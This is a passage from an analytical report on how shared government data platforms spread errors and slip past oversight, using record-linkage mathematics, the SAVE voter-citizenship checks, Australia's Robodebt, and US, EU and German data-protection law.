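Aid data can also reach a party to the conflict without any shared software. Drop Site reported that new rules ban non-profits that are unwilling to give data to the Israeli authorities. An organisation could not avoid this requirement by changing its software supplier.

### Whether aid data has reached a targeting process

The evidence shows a risk that aid data could reach a targeting process, but not that it has done so in either case. The risk is greater in Gaza than at WFP because military staff in Gaza already handle information about aid.

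The lack of a documented case is only weak reassurance, because armies rarely publish the sources they used to choose a target and freedom of information laws do not cover the UN. The improper transfers of Medicaid data came to light because American states could sue and demand documents. A displaced family in Gaza has no comparable way to find out who has looked at a delivery record.

The best-documented exposure of aid data in Gaza came from a cyberattack on WFP's self-registration system in May 2026, which exposed the personal information of 600,000 households. In *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked*, Fatafta, Coppi and Khan (2026) called on WFP to protect the Palestinians affected. WFP said the attack had not touched SCOPE and had no connection with Palantir's software, but it declined to give technical details, according to Tech for Bad. WFP also reopened the registration system before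 an independent investigation had finished. If WFP's account is right, leaving Palantir would not have prevented the breach.

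## How one wrong record affects many decisions

When several offices rely on one record, a mistake in it can affect all their decisions. The mistake may be a typing error or an outdated address. A platform can also create an error by joining correct records that belong to different people.

### How software decides that two records match

According to the survey *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), the most widely used matching method is the one Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalised in 1969. It compares two records field by field, using two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is less than 1 because people move house and clerks misspell names. The second, u, is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. The UK's Ministry of Justice, which publishes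 matching software called Splink, puts u at about 50% for sex and 0.01% for date of birth, in a population whose ages span about 30 years.

If a field agrees, the software adds a weight of log₂(m/u). If the field disagrees, it adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. The total starts at log₂(λ/(1 − λ)), where λ is the probability that two random records belong to the same person. Each extra point doubles the odds of a match, and a total of M corresponds to a match probability of 2^M/(1 + 2^M).

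In the invented city, the enforcement office wants to find tenants who owe parking penalties. Daniel Hughes owes several. He isn't a tenant, but his twin brother David is, and Daniel registered his car at David's flat while staying there. If the city has 50,000 tenants and half of all debtors are tenants, a random pair of debtor and tenant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the same person, which gives a starting weight of −16.6. The other figures are made up, except for the ministry's values of u for sex and date of birth.

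| Field | Debtor | Tenant | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | | | | | −16.6 |
| Surname | Hughes | Hughes | 0.95 | 0.005 | +7.6 |
| First name | Daniel | David | 0.90 | 0.01 | −3.3 |
| Date of birth | 14 March 1988 | 14 March 1988 | 0.95 | 0.0001 | +13.2 |
| Sex | Male | Male | 0.98 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Postcode | Same | Same | 0.60 | 0.001 | +9.2 |
| Total | | | | | +11.1 |

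The total puts the odds at more than 2,000 to 1 that Daniel and David are the same man, a probability of 99.95%.

Fellegi and Sunter's rule has two thresholds. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that the software links pairs above the upper threshold, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends those in between to a clerk. If the city sets its upper threshold at 99%, a weight of about 6.6, the software will link the twins without anyone checking. A clerk who saw two first names with the same birthday would probably think of twins at once.

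The calculation goes wrong because the standard record-linkage model assumes that fields agree or disagree independently of each other. Twins share a surname, a birthday and often an address because they are twins, but the method counts each match as separate evidence that the records belong to one person. *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (2019) calls the promise of such methods "elusive" in practice, because they need a very good statistical model to estimate the weights and thresholds.

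Splink can show how uncertain a match is, but that information can be lost at the next step. Real World Data Science's *Deduplicating and linking large datasets using Splink* (2023) works through an example that ends with a match probability of 94%, which it describes as uncertain. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*, the ministry compares people's records across prisons, probation and the courts, treats any pair above a set threshold as one person, and gives that person a new identifier. An official who sees only the identifier can't tell a 99.99% match from one that barely passed the threshold.

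### One shared record or three separate ones

Suppose a government's housing, health cover and tax offices all use the same records on 1,000,000 people. If one record in 100 is wrong, and a wrong record always produces a wrong decision, the same 10,000 people get a wrong decision from each of the three offices.

If each office keeps its own records and their errors are independent, a person has a 0.99³ chance, or about 97.03%, of avoiding any error. About 29,700 people therefore get at least one wrong decision. The chance of getting three is 0.01³, or one in a million.

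| | One shared record | Three independent records |
|---|---|---|
| People with no wrong decision | 990,000 | 970,299 |
| People with exactly one | 0 | 29,403 |
| People with exactly two | 0 | 297 |
| People with three | 10,000 | 1 |
| Total wrong decisions | 30,000 | 30,000 |

The expected number of wrong decisions is the same either way, but sharing concentrates them on about a third as many people. Roughly 19,700 people now avoid errors altogether, but the overall result is worse if the harms compound, as they often do. A family that wrongly loses a tax refund can probably manage until somebody fixes the mistake, but one that loses its refund, rent support and health cover in the same month has much less to fall back on.

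Real systems fall between these two columns. Separate offices often have errors in their records on the same people, since someone who has changed their name or moved between countries is hard for any office to track. If half of each office's errors had a shared cause like this, about 5,000 people would have a wrong record in all three uses and about 19,900 in at least one. Keeping records separate therefore protects people less than the table suggests.

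Researchers study a similar problem called algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, describe the concern that if all employers or lenders screen people with the same algorithm, an applicant who scores badly on it could be locked out of the whole market. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this pattern outcome homogenization. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) defines monoculture to also include decision-makers who rely on the same data, as offices that share a record do. It cites Creel and Hellman's argument that excluding the same people everywhere is unfair to them even if overall accuracy is high. It also reports that eight of the ten largest US federal agencies use the same service to screen job applicants.

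Not everyone accepts that monoculture is bad. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against drawing conclusions from a quick analogy with agriculture. This warning is fair for hiring, where somebody else usually gets the job when an applicant is wrongly rejected. The concern is stronger for government records, because a family's wrongful loss of health cover doesn't give that cover to another family, and there is no second tax office to apply to.

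### How sure an official needs to be

An office should act on a record only if the probability p that acting is right is high enough for that particular action. Let C1 be the loss from acting wrongly and C2 the loss from wrongly not acting. The expected loss is (1 − p)C1 from acting and pC2 from not acting, so acting is better when (1 − p)C1 < pC2, or p > C1/(C1 + C2).

For a letter about a parking penalty, C1 might be £2 for the postage and the annoyance, and C2 might be the £50 that the city fails to collect, which gives a threshold of 2/52, or about 4%. If raiding the wrong family's home is a hundred times as bad as missing a justified raid, the threshold for a raid is 100/101, or 99.01%. A 95% match is easily good enough for the letter but not nearly good enough for the raid, and even the address score of 98.95 in the ELITE user guide would fall just short. Maven's 60% accuracy in early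 tests might have been enough to choose which footage an analyst watched first, but not to select bombing targets.

A raid also depends on several facts all being right. If the match is 98% likely to be right, the address 95% and the person's legal status 97%, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 90%.

A confidence score can't simply replace p, either. A score is calibrated if about 90% of the records that score 90 turn out to be right, and likewise for other scores. ELITE's score, which is based on an address's source and age, may rank addresses sensibly without being calibrated. To check, an office would have to investigate a sample of records at each score, including some it would not otherwise have acted on.

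The letter does little harm only if people can ignore it without consequences. If the office treats silence as an admission, C1 must include the harm that follows. Officials in both the United States and Australia sent letters of this kind based on reused data.

### Immigration records and the voter rolls

The US government created the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system, or SAVE, in 1987 so that benefit agencies could check applicants' immigration status. Election offices could in theory use it too, but they rarely did. *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026) explains that these offices had to pay for each search, look up one person at a time and supply an immigration number that they seldom had. In 2025 US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the Department of Homeland Security agency that runs SAVE, dropped the fees,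 allowed bulk uploads, connected the system to Social Security and State Department records, and let officials search by Social Security number, or even its last four digits.

A USCIS official said his team had tested and released the new version of SAVE in two weeks, according to an investigation The Texas Tribune (2026) published with ProPublica. Many of its errors came from the Social Security data. Immigrants often get a Social Security number well before they become citizens, and their records aren't always updated afterward. An outdated citizenship entry probably makes little difference to someone's pension, but it matters a great deal to their right to vote. DHS's own records are more accurate, but USCIS told Missouri officials that SAVE could not search some of them without the person's immigration number, which staff can't always find. Requiring that number had made SAVE inconvenient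 for election offices, but it had also made matches more reliable.

Texas ran its roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced in October 2025 that the system had flagged 2,724 of them as potential noncitizens. Of the 84 flagged in Denton County, 12 proved that they were citizens. Election staff had registered another 14 by mistake, even though they had stated on their forms that they weren't citizens. The county got no clear answer about the other 58, so the share of wrong flags could have been anything from 14% to 83%. The county removed everyone who didn't send proof by the deadline. In Travis County, The Texas Tribune found that 11 of 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship to the state's driving-licence agency. The Washington Times (2026) later reported the county's own figure of 65.

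Missouri told county officials to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting before anyone had verified the flags. One flagged voter in Boone County had registered at his naturalisation ceremony, with help from the county clerk's staff. In January 2026, the state revised St. Louis County's list of flagged voters, cutting it from 691 names to 133.

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, has since published the first systematic study of SAVE. Stella (2026), in *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens*, reports that the system flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked, and that at least 22% of the flagged voters were citizens. The 22% figure comes from only a few places with detailed data. If both rates hold for the same million voters, SAVE flags 180 people, of whom about 40 are citizens. These errors affect few voters overall but make up more than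 a fifth of the flags because so few noncitizens are on the rolls.

Nissenbaum (2026) reports in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* that the centre concluded SAVE is valuable as an initial screen but performs poorly as the "sole arbiter" of citizenship. The action threshold leads to the same conclusion, because a flag that is right 78% of the time is enough reason for an official to look at a voter's file but not to cancel a registration.

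Official accuracy figures don't show how reliable SAVE is. USCIS told Congress that SAVE's accuracy had slipped from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025, but The Washington Times explains that this rate covers manual checks by USCIS staff. The federal housing department also cited an accuracy statistic for SAVE in its analysis of a housing rule, and EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objected that the statistic had nothing to do with how well the system verifies citizenship.

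Each office also had a reason to leave the checking to someone else. The head of verification at USCIS said it was up to the states to decide what to do with the results. A spokesperson for the Texas secretary of state said her office hadn't reviewed the flags because it is not an investigative agency. It passed the names to the counties, some of which just wrote to the voters and asked for proof of citizenship. By March 2026, DHS had also sent more than 20,000 names to its own criminal investigators. One outdated entry could therefore prevent a citizen from voting and also make them a criminal suspect.

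A presidential order required the expansion, so it was too public to be function creep in Koops's strict sense. But the Department of Homeland Security published its formal notice, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records*, at the end of October 2025, after Texas had run its voter roll through the system. A federal judge blocked the expanded system in June 2026, finding that it violated privacy law, and the Supreme Court temporarily let it resume in September. The government told the court that SAVE had by then verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

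### Robodebt

In Australia, the reused data could be correct and still produce a false debt. People on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office holds annual totals. From 2015, in a scheme now known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared those totals with the fortnightly reports to find people who had under-reported their earnings.

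The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps. The department took a person's annual income from the tax office and divided it equally among the year's 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than what the person had reported for a fortnight, the department invited them to prove that they hadn't under-reported. If they couldn't, it demanded repayment of part of their benefit.

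Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The department's method would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$13,000 in total. Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student payment. Her court case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful.

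Few people fitted the department's assumption that income was stable across the year. An analysis for the royal commission that later investigated Robodebt, which its author summarised in The Conversation, covered people who had earnings and received benefits in the same year. Fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income across the year, as did about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and 5–10% of those on parenting payments. The scheme also reduced human investigation, so fewer officials could notice that a student had obviously worked for only half the year.

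The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee's report calling for a royal commission. The tax office's figures could have been exactly right in every case, but they recorded a person's earnings for the year, and the department used them to work out something else.

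Some officials knew about the problem from the start. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that using averages in this way was unlawful. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the department while the proposal was being prepared, and that another had misled the Ombudsman, who investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme was lawful. The commission cleared four other people of corruption. Unlike the expansion of SAVE, this reuse of data depended on hiding the averaging from the people who had to approve it.

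The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government get legal advice on the whole chain of data exchange between the tax and welfare agencies, and publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. Services Australia expects people who chose an individual assessment to start receiving their money in mid-2028, about thirteen years after the scheme began (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

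### When one correction is enough

The best argument for a shared record is that one correction fixes it for every office. In the earlier example, suppose each of the three offices has a 50% chance of noticing a given error within a year. With separate records, half of the 30,000 errors remain after a year. With a shared record, an error remains only if all three offices miss it, and the chance of that is 12.5%. Only 1,250 wrong records are left, and they affect 3,750 decisions instead of 15,000.

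That is a very large advantage, but the offices get it only if they look for errors, and the handling of SAVE's flags suggests that each office may assume another has looked. They also have to read the live record, because a correction at the source doesn't reach exported copies or reopen decisions officials have already made from them. In April 2026 the Texas secretary of state asked USCIS to tell her office if it confirmed that anyone it had flagged was a citizen. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that her office had received no answer by July.

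USCIS sent amended results to Missouri and four other states in November 2025, and the following January Missouri told counties to restore voters whom SAVE had flagged in error. The correction depended on a chain of people, from the federal official who sent the new file to the county clerk who changed each voter's status. This process works reliably only if the source keeps a list of who received each record and tells them when it changes. Any names that DHS had passed to its investigators would also need to be corrected.

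The twins have a different problem. Both of their files are accurate, so neither brother has anything to correct, but the link between the files is wrong. If an official removes the link by hand, the software may create it again the next time it runs, unless somebody has recorded a decision that Daniel and David are different people. *Running Splink in Production at the Ministry of Justice* (Ministry of Justice, 2026) describes matching records every week while keeping the results auditable and recoverable. A system like that lets officials find and undo a bad link, provided one of the brothers finds out and complains.

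Fixing errors can also mean connecting more data. SAVE improved when USCIS added passport records, and one supporter told The Washington Times that the government should link tax records as well. Linking them would probably spare some citizens a wrongful flag, but it would also make SAVE useful for more purposes, and someone would have to work out how accurate it needs to be for each new one.

A single correction works best for facts that mean the same thing to every office, such as a date of birth. Income and address often mean different things to different offices. The annual income totals used in Robodebt could all have been correct and still produced wrong debts, because the scheme averaged them across fortnights, while benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight.

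## Oversight when the law judges each use separately

An outdated record can affect decisions in several offices, but the officials who review a platform normally look at one office's use of it. Military lawyers advise commanders on whether a strike complies with the law of war, and others review new weapons before the forces adopt them. Privacy officers assess databases of personal records. Health regulators check how hospitals and insurers handle patients' data, and each department's auditors check its spending. Dividing the work makes sense because a lawyer who can judge whether a bridge is a lawful target may know little about medical confidentiality.

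### What falls between the reviewers

Suppose one shared installation serves a health ministry, a welfare office and an army.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer decides | What the reviewer has little reason to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons lawyer | Whether a weapon or strike is lawful | Which civilian records the installation also holds |
| Privacy officer | Whether a database has a lawful purpose and a proper notice | Whether its data is accurate enough for other offices' decisions |
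| Health regulator | Whether a hospital may disclose a patient's record | What an agency outside the health system does with it next |
| Departmental auditor | Whether the department got what it paid for | How far other departments rely on the same supplier |

All four could do their jobs well and approve everything they review without anyone considering whether these records belong in one installation or who can change its permissions.

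This gap widens as the platform grows. Ten uses get ten reviews, but they form 45 pairs that could share data. An eleventh use adds one review and ten more pairs. Access controls will prevent sharing within many of these pairs, but somebody has to check that the controls work.

Small risks also add up. A reviewer may reasonably accept a use that has a 2% chance of serious misuse in a year. With ten such uses, if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious misuse that year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, but no reviewer had to decide whether 18% was acceptable.

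### The US Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main American law on the personal records that federal agencies keep. It applies to a "system of records", meaning a group of records that an agency searches by a person's name or identifying number. Records that an agency looks up only by street would fall outside the definition. A platform can contain many such systems, and the law treats each one separately.

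For each system, the agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice describes the people and records the system covers, who may receive the records and how long the agency keeps them. To add a new kind of disclosure, the agency must give the public at least 30 days to comment. The notice need not name the software, so anyone who wants to know everything a platform does has to find every notice and work out which ones involve that platform.

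The agency then needs the person's consent to disclose a record, unless an exception applies. The broadest exception is "routine use", a disclosure, even a rare one, for a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected the record. The agency must have listed the use in the notice, but it also writes the notice, so it makes the first judgement about what is compatible. Somebody who disagrees can send a comment or sue.

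Another exception lets employees of the same agency see a record if they need it for their work. An entire department can count as one agency, and DHS, which contains both the Federal Emergency Management Agency and ICE, has long treated itself that way. On that reading, an immigration officer who needed a disaster victim's record for work could see it even if no routine use allowed it.

Congress came closer to regulating the links between databases in 1988, when it added rules on computer matching. Agencies that compare records to check who is eligible for federal benefits must sign a written agreement, and a board inside each agency must approve it. The agreement lasts at most 18 months and can be extended for a year, and officials must verify a match before they cut anyone's benefits. These are good rules, but they mainly cover benefits and the government's own payroll, so they generally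 don't apply when ICE compares records to find people to deport.

The Act also depends on agencies publishing notices on time. DHS published its notice for the expanded SAVE system too late for comments to affect Texas's search of its voter roll.

### Purpose limitation in Europe

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that wants to use personal data for a new purpose must compare that purpose with the one for which it first collected the data, unless the person consents or a specific law permits the new use. The organisation considers how closely the purposes are related, the circumstances in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards it can add.

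If the invented city were in the EU, its lawyers would have to apply this test before the enforcement office got tenants' addresses. Boiler repairs have little to do with parking penalties. Tenants can hardly refuse to tell their landlord where they live, and the new use could bring a debt collector to the door. In the plan's favor, an address is not especially sensitive, and the city would release nothing else. The plan would probably fail the test, so the city would need consent or a law that allowed it.

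The test always compares a new use with the original purpose, which gives real protection against function creep. A city that has extended a housing database from repairs to welfare visits cannot justify using it for fraud investigations by showing that these resemble welfare visits. But because the test considers one new purpose at a time, it does not assess whether twenty compatible uses have together turned the database into something tenants would not recognise.

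The GDPR also requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing, and lets an organisation cover several similar operations in one assessment. A city could assess its whole platform this way. It could also assess each application separately, and the rule would not require anyone to read those assessments together.

A separate EU directive covers police work and lets the police reuse data for another policing purpose if a law authorises the reuse and it is necessary and proportionate. EU data-protection law does not cover national security. Each of the three sets of rules makes sense on its own, but one installation could hold data governed by all three.

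### One product in a hospital and an army

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mostly by their intended purpose, meaning the use the supplier describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. High-risk uses include ranking patients in an emergency department, deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and many applications in policing and immigration. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties would not normally apply to a tool that schedules operating theatres, even if it ran on the same platform as the emergency tool.

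The Act excludes systems that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" matters when a company sells the same product to both military and civilian customers, as it might with software that ranks casualties by how urgently they need treatment.

| Situation | What the AI Act covers |
|---|---|
| The company sells it only to armies, for military use | Nothing |
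| The company sells it to hospitals and armies | The product, because it also has a civilian purpose, but not the armies' use of it |
| An army adopts a version made for hospitals | The hospitals' use, but not the army's |
| A civilian hospital borrows an army's version during a flood | The hospital's use, and the hospital has to make sure that the system complies |

A supplier therefore can't exempt a product from the Act by selling it to the military. But a regulator who examines the hospital's version has no authority over the army's use. If the army discovered that the software consistently ranked burns too low, the Act would not oblige it to warn the hospital's regulator. The supplier would know about both uses, and might be the only organisation that did.

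A general platform also has no single intended purpose. Parts of it may not count as AI, since the Act's definition covers only systems that infer their outputs, which excludes an ordinary database search. If an agency takes a tool that was not high-risk and gives it a high-risk purpose, the agency can become the "provider" in law and take on the supplier's duties. An official who spends an afternoon turning a repairs chatbot into one that assesses benefit claims may not realise that the agency has taken on those duties.

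Most of these duties have not begun. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as benefits, policing and emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

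The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025. One forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. According to Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, police analysis tools that this ban doesn't cover still regularly count as high-risk. For these tools, the German constitution currently sets stricter limits than the parts of the Act already in force.

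### The German judgment on police data analysis

In 2018 the German state of Hesse passed a law allowing its police to link separate databases and search across them. Hamburg passed an almost identical law in 2019. Hesse's police used the power thousands of times a year through hessenDATA, a platform that runs on Palantir's Gotham, while Hamburg's police had not yet used theirs. A group of complainants challenged both laws in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, with support from the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), an organisation that brings test cases.

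The Federal Constitutional Court ruled against both laws on 16 February 2023 in *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). The judges did not object to data analysis in principle. The states had argued that police face ever larger and more varied streams of data, and that ordinary searches are too slow to find signs of terrorism or organised crime. The judges accepted that analysis could reveal threats the police would otherwise miss, and that no less intrusive method worked as well.

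They then examined two separate intrusions on people's right to control their personal data. One comes from reusing old records. If the police use a record for a new purpose, that purpose must be serious enough to have justified collecting the record. For example, if officers tap a phone to prevent a murder and overhear something about a stolen bicycle, they generally can't use the recording to look for the bicycle, because they could never have tapped the phone for that.

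The other intrusion comes from the analysis itself. Combining a witness statement, a traffic stop and a list of phone contacts can reveal something about a person that none of these records contains, and can come close to producing a full profile. The judges concluded that purpose limitation might not protect people enough against this. A police force could have a valid reason to reuse every record and still need a further reason to combine them.

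How strong that reason has to be depends on how deeply the law lets the police look.

| What the law permits | What the police need |
|---|---|
| Very broad data or far-reaching methods, such as automated profiles | An identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty or something of similar weight |
| A less serious intrusion, because the law restricts the data and methods | An identifiable danger to something of at least considerable weight, or a lower threshold if the interest at stake is especially weighty |
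| Only what officers could realistically have found by hand, more slowly, or a search for dangerous places that produces no personal information | Possibly no more than compliance with purpose limitation |

An "identifiable danger" means, roughly, that facts already point to a particular kind of harm and to the people who may cause it, even if the harm is not imminent. The judges also considered an analysis more intrusive if it had a high error rate, was likely to discriminate, or produced links that were hard to retrace. A bad matching rule therefore causes more mistakes and also raises the legal standard the analysis must meet.

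Both laws failed because they allowed almost unlimited data and methods without requiring an identifiable danger. Hesse's police said that in practice they ran an analysis only if they already suspected a crime, but this was not enough because it still did not require an identifiable danger. The most powerful kinds of analysis were not yet available, but the judges assessed what the law would permit if the software improved. This partly answers Kornweitz's complaint that people look only at what a system currently does.

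The Federal Constitutional Court (2023) voided Hamburg's provision immediately but let Hesse keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under strict conditions. Officers needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime, and reason to expect similar crimes that would endanger lives or the security of the state. They had to justify each analysis in writing and leave out data from the most intrusive sources, such as phone taps and undercover investigators.

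This judgment comes closer than the Privacy Act or the GDPR to examining a platform as a whole, because it requires a separate justification for joining data. However, it covers only police powers under two state laws, so it does not establish how to assess an installation that also serves a hospital.

### What German lawmakers did next

The judgment made police data analysis more common because it explained what a valid law would look like, which allowed other states to write one. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of new federal and state legislation. It notes that the court asked lawmakers for improvements without ruling the tool out, as in almost three dozen earlier decisions on the information powers of security agencies.

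On the same day, Bavaria's interior minister promised a legal basis for the state's own analysis system, VeRA, that would take full account of the ruling, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). VeRA also runs on Gotham. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* alleges that the Bavarian police then used VeRA for at least a year without any legal basis.

Hesse rewrote its law in 2023, and GFF went back to court. GFF argues that the state left the police to write the essential rules themselves. Its complaint of 21 June 2024, *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (Singelnstein, 2024), challenges several parts of the new provision. GFF filed another complaint, against Bavaria, in July 2025. Both complaints were still pending when GFF last updated its account, so its view that the new laws fall short remains one side's argument.

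GFF's October 2022 complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia ended differently. The state amended its law extensively in late 2025, and in February 2026 the court declined to hear the case. The police there can still use Gotham. The court did not approve the new law by declining the case, but a state can evidently outlast a challenge by amending its law while the case is pending.

The federal government wants similar powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. In mid-September 2026, the plan was still a government draft, and *Coole neue KI-Welt für Polizei und Dienste*, an article in the left-wing newspaper analyse & kritik, said parliament would probably pass it within six months. The Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026), a notice of 20 October, still called the powers "planned". Rohrbach (2026) objects in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des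 digitalen Zeitalters* that the bills do nothing to stop officers from searching everyone's data to find one suspect.

Lawmakers could have avoided much of this argument by restricting the data. According to Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, the court explained in detail how to make an analysis less intrusive, above all through the choice of databases. They find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of this advice. One likely reason is that a narrower law would give the police a less useful tool, and a broad law causes the legislature no trouble until a court rejects it several years later.

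Botta (2026) argues in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* that the intrusion begins before anyone runs an analysis, when the police merge records about suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool. Botta considers the current laws unconstitutional because they set no time limits for keeping this data and no threshold for adding it. If the court agrees, the law will govern the platform itself, because states will have to justify the existence of the pool as well as each search of it.

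### What suppliers tell public buyers

Reviewers need to know how a platform works to examine it, and much of what they know comes from the supplier. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies what American suppliers disclose when governments ask. The GovAI Coalition, a network of state and local governments, gives suppliers a form with 23 open questions about their AI systems. The researchers scored 39 completed forms on several topics, using a scale from one to three, and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies.

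Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on intended use and its limits. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. One supplier wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned some way of measuring performance. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products.

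The interviews help explain why. Many suppliers saw the form as a chance to advertise, since the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable list. They also worried that competitors would obtain their methods through freedom of information requests. Some did not know the answers, because they had built their products on another company's language model.

The suppliers were mostly small firms, and none of those interviewed had more than 200 staff, so the scores are weak evidence about Palantir, which publishes extensive manuals. But an agency can't learn from a general manual how often the software will match the wrong people in its own records. The study also points to a problem for laws built around intended use. Suppliers are most forthcoming on this topic, but for a general platform their answer is also the one most likely to go out of date. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using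 the forms to start a conversation, and adding independent audits, pilots and tests.

### Whether centralised systems are harder to oversee

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, give some reason to doubt that a government can avoid the problem just by keeping its systems separate. They compared six AI systems in six countries across ten stages, from the original idea through purchasing and testing to current use. Their sources included investigative reports, audits and procurement notices. They expected to find different warning signs in democracies and autocracies, but found many of the same ones in both.

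Centralised systems often escaped formal oversight because few people had the power to object to the executive that ran them. Moscow, for example, introduced the face-recognition system Sfera so that metro passengers could pay more easily. Police later used it to find people who had taken part in protests, and had detained 141 people this way by 2022. Russia's law on biometric data exempts law enforcement.

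In fragmented systems, by contrast, responsibility was spread so widely that nobody clearly held it. The American company Flock Safety supplies licence-plate cameras to police forces, businesses and residents' associations, and the customers own the data they collect. Informal sharing between customers has let federal agencies get around state laws. Police must record a reason for each search, but many reasons are too vague to audit.

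The comparison suggests that a shared government platform could combine both weaknesses. Data and technical control may be in one place, while legal responsibility is spread across a dozen agencies that each answer for one use. The comparison can't show which arrangement is worse, because six systems are too few, their purposes differ greatly, and the researchers looked for features that enable abuse before considering features that prevent it.

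### A register, fresh approval and expiry dates

A public register listing the legal basis, data sources and approver for each of a platform's uses is probably the cheapest remedy, and the others would be difficult without it. If CMS had needed to publish an entry before it sent Medicaid records to DHS in June 2025, the states could have gone to court before the data moved. In Bavaria, a register would have shown that VeRA had no legal basis for a year.

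A register is less useful if its entries are vague, though, and an agency could fill one with phrases as vague as those on the suppliers' forms. The AI Act will eventually require public authorities to register their high-risk uses in an EU database, but the public will not be able to see entries on policing and immigration, and military uses will not be included at all. A public entry for Maven could still have listed weapon ranking as a new function without identifying any targets, and a parliamentary committee could see the rest in private.

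Requiring fresh approval for each new use would make somebody decide openly, as Koops wants. The rule would have to cover new users and harsher consequences as well as new applications. The German test is a sensible way to set the level of approval. A manager could approve a map of closed roads, while a new way of picking out individuals for arrest would need a legislative vote.

Approval also depends on what the approvers know. The cabinet committee that considered Robodebt never saw the legal advice against it. Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, similarly argues that parliaments can't hold a government to account for software they know too little about. Requiring each request to include the legal advice and test results would do more good than adding another layer of approval.

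Expiry dates reverse the usual burden, because a use ends unless somebody argues for keeping it. The American matching agreements already work this way. The deadline for Hesse led the state to pass a new law, though the second complaint shows that a deadline can't guarantee a good law. Renewals can easily become a formality unless the agency has to report how often it used the tool and how often the tool was wrong.

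There should also be a time limit on keeping data. In its *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024) on the Federal Criminal Police Office, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the police must in principle delete data once they have closed the case for which they collected it. This requirement conflicts directly with the appeal of a large analysis platform, where an old record may become useful at any time. Sania and colleagues also recommend fixed retention limits and strict rules on sharing data between agencies.

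### One auditor for the whole platform

Even with a register, approvals and expiry dates, oversight can still review each use separately. An auditor therefore needs the authority to examine all the uses together, including the links between them. The auditor could add an invented person to one source database and check which offices can see the record on their screens. With SAVE, an auditor could have traced one outdated citizenship entry through every office that relied on it.

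The Government Accountability Office comes closest to this role in the United States, but it makes recommendations and cannot stop a use. In Germany, the federal government and each state have their own data-protection authorities, so a platform serving both levels would still have several auditors unless those authorities agreed to work together.

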